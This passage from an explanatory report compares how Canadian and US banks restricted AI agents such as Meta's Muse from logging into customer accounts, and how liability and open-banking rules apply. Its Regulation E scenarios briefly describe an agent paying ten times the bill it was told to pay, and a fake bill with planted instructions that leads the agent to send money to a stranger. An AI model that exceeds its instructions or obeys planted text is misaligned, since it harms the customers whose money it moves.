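A bank worried about fraud would block agents that use customers' passwords, and so would a bank worried about losing deposits. Both concerns probably played some part in the October decisions, but it is harder to tell whether the security concern would have been enough by itself.

RBC's internal security review would help test the bank's explanation for the block, but RBC has not published it. That explanation would be more credible if the reviewers measured specific failures and recommended a block, and less credible if documents showed concern about losing deposits or app traffic.

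A better test will come when an agent company offers to meet the banks' demands. Suppose Meta offered a read-only connection that used no password and that the bank could revoke at any time. This would remove most of the risk of an unwanted payment, though not the risk of leaked data. A bank that still refused, without naming a remaining danger, would look as though it was protecting its business. So would RBC if it launched its own payment agent with weaker limits than it demanded from others.

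If a bank let agents pay bills but not transfer money to other banks, that would be weaker evidence that it was trying to keep deposits, because it could also be guarding against fraudsters, who want transfers to new accounts. It would be fairer to compare two transfers of similar risk, such as one to the customer's own verified account at a rival bank and one to a saved payee.

Once the new system starts, banks will have to file a report when they refuse to share data. The Bank of Canada could use these reports to check, across many cases, whether refusals follow security problems or fall mostly on the bank's competitors. The reports will cover only accredited companies and read access, so they won't settle the question for agents that pay bills.

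Competition law offers another way to get evidence. The Competition Bureau can investigate a dominant company that shuts out rivals, and can ask a court to order it to hand over documents. Since June 2025, private parties have also had wider rights to seek permission to bring such cases to the Competition Tribunal. They would have to show more than that four banks took the same position within three days. An agreement between the banks could be illegal, but companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and the timing alone is weak evidence of an agreement because Muse had reached all their customers at about the same time.

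## How do the US banks' policies compare?

Large US banks began blocking agents about two weeks before RBC did, and for similar reasons. Several still let customers share balances through an approved connection, which none of the Canadian banks has offered to agents. Several have also rewritten their customer agreements to make the customer pay for an agent's mistakes. But US customers have some protection that Canadians lack, because a US federal law covers most electronic transfers from personal accounts and a bank can't remove that protection by contract.

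### JPMorgan Chase and Dimon's warning

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on the bank's third-quarter earnings call on October 13 that it would not allow "just any outside agent to come in" because that was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan, according to Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Dimon thought rogue agents could number in the thousands.

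Dimon and his chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, also warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something they didn't want. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that Barnum called credential sharing insecure and said the bank blocks "some" of the services that let agents move money this way. He may have meant that JPMorgan tolerates the others, or that it can't detect them all. The second reading fits what a spokesperson told Hong, promising that the bank would refuse an agent "when we detect" one using a customer's credentials.

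On October 27, two weeks after the warning about liability and the same day as RBC's memo, JPMorgan changed the terms of its digital services to forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets in an outside AI anyway now takes on all risks and losses, even if the agent does something unintended, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*. JPMorgan also has a technical block.

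JPMorgan still supports data sharing through open banking providers, and Muse can connect to accounts through one of them, Plaid. Plaid's announcement, which Hong quotes, lists balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. A JPMorgan customer can presumably still ask Muse for their chequing account balance, as long as Muse gets it through Plaid and not the bank's login page. JPMorgan says it is also working on a safer way to give agents access.

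It is unconfirmed whether JPMorgan also stops agents from paying with customers' cards. Its executives' reported remarks concern logins, accounts and services that move money. Blocking card payments would be a much bigger step, because an agent that pays a shop by card doesn't use the bank's website. JPMorgan would have to tell from the card transaction that an agent had made the purchase, and then decline a payment the customer probably wanted.

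### Bank of America and Citi

Bank of America described its limits as temporary. It told CNBC in an October 14 interview that they would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for a payment an AI authorizes, Albu reports. It also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and was working with agent companies so that customers don't lose track of funds an agent has moved. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes this work as writing liability rules with the developers. RBC also wanted to establish who is responsible, but it has not said it is negotiating with Meta or anyone else.

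On October 27 Bank of America also warned customers not to give agents their credentials.

Citi's rule is stricter. It bars third-party agents from logging in to customers' accounts or making transactions in its digital banking platforms, but customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access. Once consumer-driven banking starts, a Canadian bank could do roughly the same by blocking agents from logging in and sharing data through another channel.

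In the week of November 16, Citi added liability terms. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that the updated agreement makes customers responsible for agents that act on their behalf. The agreement treats everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Colliander, citing TechCrunch, says the customer also bears the loss if the AI tool leaks the login. Citi's own AI agents are exempt from the new terms.

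Two smaller banks took similar steps at about the same time. PNC changed its terms the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers an equivalent notice.

### Wells Fargo's proof of revocation

Wells Fargo's new section on outside AI agents, in force since November 24, instead deals mostly with what happens after an agent gains access. The bank treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them. It does not have to check what the agent is allowed to do, and it says it does not monitor or review agents' transactions. Customers use agents at their own risk and are responsible for actions that go beyond what they allowed.

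Wells Fargo's most unusual term covers ending an agent's access. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. The customer stays liable until the bank receives notice. According to Colliander, American Banker, which first reported the terms, thought Wells Fargo was the first bank to tie liability to this kind of proof.

Wells Fargo says customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen. That is true of Muse. Someone who tells Muse to stop paying bills does so in Meta's app, and if the password still works, the bank can't tell that anything changed. But the term requires customers to keep records that most wouldn't think to keep. It also doesn't address what happens if the customer does everything right and the agent carries on anyway, a gap that Elaine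 Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, pointed out to American Banker.

### Morgan Stanley, Schwab and Robinhood

Morgan Stanley had started to restrict outside agents by October 22. Barmann writes that it banned all third-party access to customer accounts, which would shut out budgeting services as well as agents, but EconoTimes, relaying the same Axios report, mentions only outside agents. The narrower version is more likely because Axios itself described the measure as a block on third-party agents.

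Charles Schwab blocks agents' logins but offers the clearest example among these firms of a separate route made for AI models. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *划清界限* (2026), reports that outside models can use a dedicated server to look up balances and research, but not to transfer money. The server uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting AI models to data and tools. Schwab decides which requests the server answers, so a model can't move money through it even if the model makes a mistake or a malicious email misleads it.

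Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, has given two reasons for blocking the others. One is that neither the firm nor the customer controls a third-party agent, so nobody knows who is responsible when it goes wrong. The other, which Barmann quotes from Reuters, is that Schwab wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but "the experience" sounds more commercial, since a customer who asks Muse about a portfolio isn't looking at Schwab's app.

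**Robinhood**, a US online broker, instead allows AI agents. In 2026 it launched Agentic Trading, which lets agents trade stocks for a user, and an Agentic Credit Card, which lets them make purchases. Wealth Professional reports that the company warns users that agents can make errors and leaves users to monitor their accounts.

Robinhood lets agents trade, whereas Schwab's server only answers queries. But Robinhood has not rejected the other firms' view of liability. A user whose agent buys the wrong stock seems to be in much the same position as a Wells Fargo customer whose agent pays the wrong bill. Because Robinhood allows agents, it can at least design its service for them, and it would find it harder to argue that a customer broke a rule by using one.

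A German bank, Scalable Capital, has tried something in between. In August it let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Hong reports. The assistants can analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan and place trades that the user approves, but they can't make payments or withdraw money. A bad trade could still lose the customer money, but an attacker who took over the assistant would have more trouble getting money out of the account.

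### The two countries side by side

In the table, "technical" means the firm detects and blocks agents, and "contractual" means its agreement or stated rules forbid them. "Not reported" means the information wasn't in public statements or news coverage. The losses column gives each firm's own position, which the law may override.

| Firm | Date (2026) | Type of measure | Account access | Card purchases | Who bears losses | Approved route |
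|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | October 27 | Technical, by its wording | None behind the login | Testing with Visa | Customer who shared a password | None announced |
| BMO | October 28 | Stated prohibition | None | Testing with Visa | Not reported for agents | None announced |
| CIBC | October 29 | Unclear | No direct access | Testing with Visa | Customer who contributed to the loss | None announced |
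| TD | October 29 | Unclear | No direct access | Testing with Visa | Customer who shared a password | None announced |
| Scotiabank | October 29 | Unclear | Limited | Testing with Visa | Not reported | None announced |
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13; terms October 27 | Technical and contractual | No login with customer's credentials | Block unconfirmed | Customer | Read-only, through open banking providers |
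| Bank of America | October 14; warning October 27 | Technical, according to PYMNTS | Agents can't move money | Not reported | Customer may be liable, subject to consumer protections | Read-only; more in development |
| Citi | By October 19; terms in mid-November | Technical, according to PYMNTS, and contractual | No login or transactions | Not reported | Customer, even if someone hacks the agent | Read-only, through certain open banking providers |
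| Wells Fargo | November 24 | Terms that shift the risk; no ban reported | At the customer's own risk | Not reported | Customer, until the bank has notice | Not reported |
| Morgan Stanley | By October 22 | Technical | Third-party agents blocked | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Schwab | By mid-October | Technical | No login by agents | Not reported | Unclear, according to its chief executive | Own read-only server |
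| Robinhood | Exact date not reported | None; offers its own service | Agents can trade | Own card for agents | User must monitor the account | Trading and purchases |

Most of these firms don't want an outside agent to sign in with a customer's password, and they especially don't want it to move money. Canadian banks may have followed the American ones, since RBC's chief executive said in the week after Dimon's call that he was considering a block. But Muse reached Canada at about the same time, so Canadian banks would have had to decide whether to block agents even without the American example.

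Usage also seems to be low in both countries. RBC said a small portion of its clients use agents. Colliander reports that Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that most people in her firm's data don't know what agents are, let alone use them. PYMNTS reports that 37% of heavy AI users rely mainly on AI to manage their money, but heavy users aren't typical, and some of them may only ask a chatbot about a budget rather than give an agent their password.

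The biggest practical difference is read access. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab all let customers share at least their balances with outside software without going through the login page. Customers in Canada mostly have to wait for consumer-driven banking, so a block on logins affects them more. An American who wants Muse to summarise monthly spending can often use an approved connection, while an RBC customer may have to export the transactions and give Muse the file.

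The US banks have also been more explicit about liability. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo address AI agents in their contracts, and no Canadian bank is known to do so. Canadian customers therefore have to work out their liability from older rules about passwords, which are just as strict.

Wealth Professional reports that RBC, BMO, CIBC, Scotiabank and TD have joined Visa's Agentic Ready program in Canada. The program lets banks use live cards and real merchants to test card payments that AI agents start. The tests can cover enrolling a customer's card, replacing its number with a substitute and approving the transaction.

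These banks are therefore not opposed to agents that spend money. They prefer card payments to logins because the agent sees no balances, the bank can decline each purchase, and the card network can attach limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, registers agents and attaches the user's limits to each purchase. Scotiabank's Martin Ho has distinguished between letting AI buy C$10 paper towels and letting it book a C$10,000 trip, and the C$180 electricity bill is closer in amount to the paper towels.

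The evidence that banks worry about losing deposits is more direct in the United States than in Canada. Albu, summarising the Financial Times, reports that US lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money into products that pay more. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold US$1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost about US$47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

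That figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on all of that money, including what people and companies keep at hand for next week's bills. Lenders can also argue publicly that they use cheap deposits to fund loans. Meanwhile, JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own product for sweeping customers' cash. Luca Cian of the University of Virginia told Wired that banks are locking out external agents while they build their own.

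This shows that large banks discuss risks to deposits as well as fraud when they talk to regulators about agents, but leave the threat to deposits out of their statements to customers. It doesn't prove that RBC had the same motive.

### What US law does with an agent's mistake

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, including online bill payments and transfers through Zelle, a US service much like Interac e-Transfer. They generally do not cover wire transfers or purchases of securities through a broker, so they do not apply to a bad trade by a Robinhood agent.

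Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it loses at most US$50. After that, the limit rises to US$500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on losses from transfers made after those 60 days.

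There is an exception when a customer gives someone a card or password. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the regulation's official commentary, the customer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker takes more than the customer agreed to.

Colliander reports that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software itself probably doesn't qualify. A bank could still argue that the transfer was authorized, for either of two reasons. The first is that the customer gave the password to Meta, which is an organization. The second is that Muse is only a tool and the customer started the transfer, as they would by scheduling an automatic payment.

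Suppose the customer with the electricity bill lives in Ohio and Muse makes the same two mistakes, with the amounts in US dollars.

**Muse pays the electricity company $1,800 instead of $180.** The customer probably has no claim against the bank, because Muse had the password and went beyond its instructions, much like the co-worker in the commentary. The customer also benefits, by getting a credit with the electricity company. Regulation E separately requires banks to correct errors, including incorrect transfers, but here the bank sent exactly the amount entered on its payment form. The customer has to get the money back from the electricity company, which is about the same result as at RBC or TD.

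**A fake bill makes Muse send $1,800 to a stranger.** Either the bank or the customer could win this case. The bank would argue that Muse made the transfer, that the customer gave Muse the password, and that it doesn't matter if Muse exceeded the customer's instructions. The customer would argue that the attacker started the transfer by planting instructions in the bill, that the attacker never had permission or a password from the customer, and that the customer got nothing from the transfer. On that view, the transfer is unauthorized, and a customer who reports it promptly would lose at most US$50.

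The Act helps the customer's argument by putting the burden on the bank to show that a transfer was authorized. Under the commentary, a bank also can't use a customer's carelessness to increase the customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. An American bank therefore has to show that the transfer falls within the exception, not just that it was unwise to trust Muse. At RBC, a customer who shares the password loses the guarantee's protection, whoever caused the loss.

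US and Canadian treatment of customers differs most if a thief steals the password from the agent company and transfers money without using the agent. The transfer is probably unauthorized under Regulation E, because the customer gave the password to the company, not to the thief. RBC's and TD's agreements, read literally, would make the customer bear the same loss.

### How much do the new contract terms change?

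The Act does not let customers sign away their rights under it. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge this by limiting their terms to what the law allows. When an agent pays the wrong amount, the terms mostly repeat what Regulation E already implies. Citi's term about hacked agents looks weaker, at least when a thief has taken the login and made the transfer.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof is harder to judge. Under Regulation E, a customer withdraws permission by notifying the bank, so Wells Fargo can reasonably say that telling Muse to stop is not enough. But the regulation does not require the customer to keep evidence of what happened in another company's app. If Duffus's customer had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission, the agent's later transfers should count as unauthorized even without a screenshot from Meta. If the customer had told only Meta, the exception would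 probably still apply, and proof of that message might not help. The safest course is to tell the bank and change the password.

Neither the terms nor the regulation deals with vague instructions to an agent. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals, not every click. A customer who asks Muse to "keep the bills paid" has not set a clear limit on its authority. Even with a complete log, it could be difficult to work out afterwards whether that request covered a particular payment.

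Regulators' attitude may be changing. Albu reported in October that regulators had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, although officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize an autonomous system and who is liable. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair. A regulator can approve of keeping agents out and still object to a contract that makes the customer bear the whole loss when the bank fails to keep them out.

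A US customer can also sue under the Act and recover legal fees if they win, which makes a claim over $1,800 more realistic. A Canadian customer would be arguing mainly about the wording of the bank's agreement.

### Are US banks required to share data?

Chouiekh says that banks in the US, the UK and the EU are broadly required to let consumers share data with approved third parties, which is at best half right for the US.

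Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires banks to give customers their account information on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Bureau didn't finish those rules until October 2024. They would have required the largest banks to start sharing data through an API in April 2026, without charging for it. A bank trade group, a Kentucky bank and that state's bankers' association sued the Bureau the day it released the rules.

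Under new leadership, the Bureau came to oppose its own rule and began reconsidering it in August 2025. Its questions included whether banks should be able to charge fees and who counts as a customer's representative. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. No replacement was in force at the end of 2025, and whether one has taken effect during 2026 is unconfirmed. Unless one has, the United States has a statutory mandate but no enforceable rule on how banks must carry it out.

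US banks therefore offer read access largely through contracts with companies such as Plaid. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a new agreement under which Plaid pays for access. A bank can raise the price or, when a contract ends, refuse to renew it. It could also write a contract that lets budgeting apps, but not AI agents, use the data.

Canada has a law and draft regulations but no working system, while the US has a working system whose rules are in doubt. An American with Muse is better off for now, but a Canadian may have the firmer right later, because a participating bank will be able to refuse only for one of a few stated reasons.

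The 2024 US rule would also have been easier for Meta to use. A company had to commit to certain duties and get the customer's consent, which lasted up to a year, but it did not need accreditation from a central bank. The rule covered balances, transactions and the account details an app needs to start a payment. It would not have required banks to accept payment orders from an agent or let one log in. JPMorgan's October block would have been compatible with the rule, as RBC's is likely to be with the Canadian Act.

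Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing Poppy, a protocol for how a personal agent identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission. Hong reports that Meta pointed to Poppy after declining to say whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks block agents. If Poppy works, it would supply the identification that banks say is missing. No bank in either country is reported to have agreed to accept it.

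### The Canadian banks' American branches

TD, BMO and RBC all own US banks, and none of them has publicly said that its October policy applies there.

TD's US bank already discouraged a practice similar to using a personal AI agent. *Your Security and Fintech Apps*, an undated TD page for US customers, says that sharing credentials is "contrary to the terms of our agreements" and that TD won't be responsible for any resulting harm. The page is about budgeting apps and similar services and doesn't mention AI agents, but a customer who gives an agent their password is doing what it warns against. The page also describes a data access agreement with Finicity, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, as groundwork for a more secure way to share data.

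TD can't disclaim as much liability in the US as the page suggests, because Regulation E would probably still limit the customer's loss if a thief stole the password from an app.

BMO did not name a country in its statement, so the statement could also apply to BMO's US bank. But the spokesperson was answering the Canadian Press about Canadian banks, so the statement is weak evidence that the rule covers American customers.

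RBC's US bank, City National, is based in Los Angeles and has its own name and online banking. RBC's block covers "authenticated RBC digital properties", which could mean everything RBC owns or only what carries the RBC brand. A customer with accounts at both banks can therefore be sure that RBC doesn't want Muse to log in to the Canadian one, but not whether the block also covers City National.
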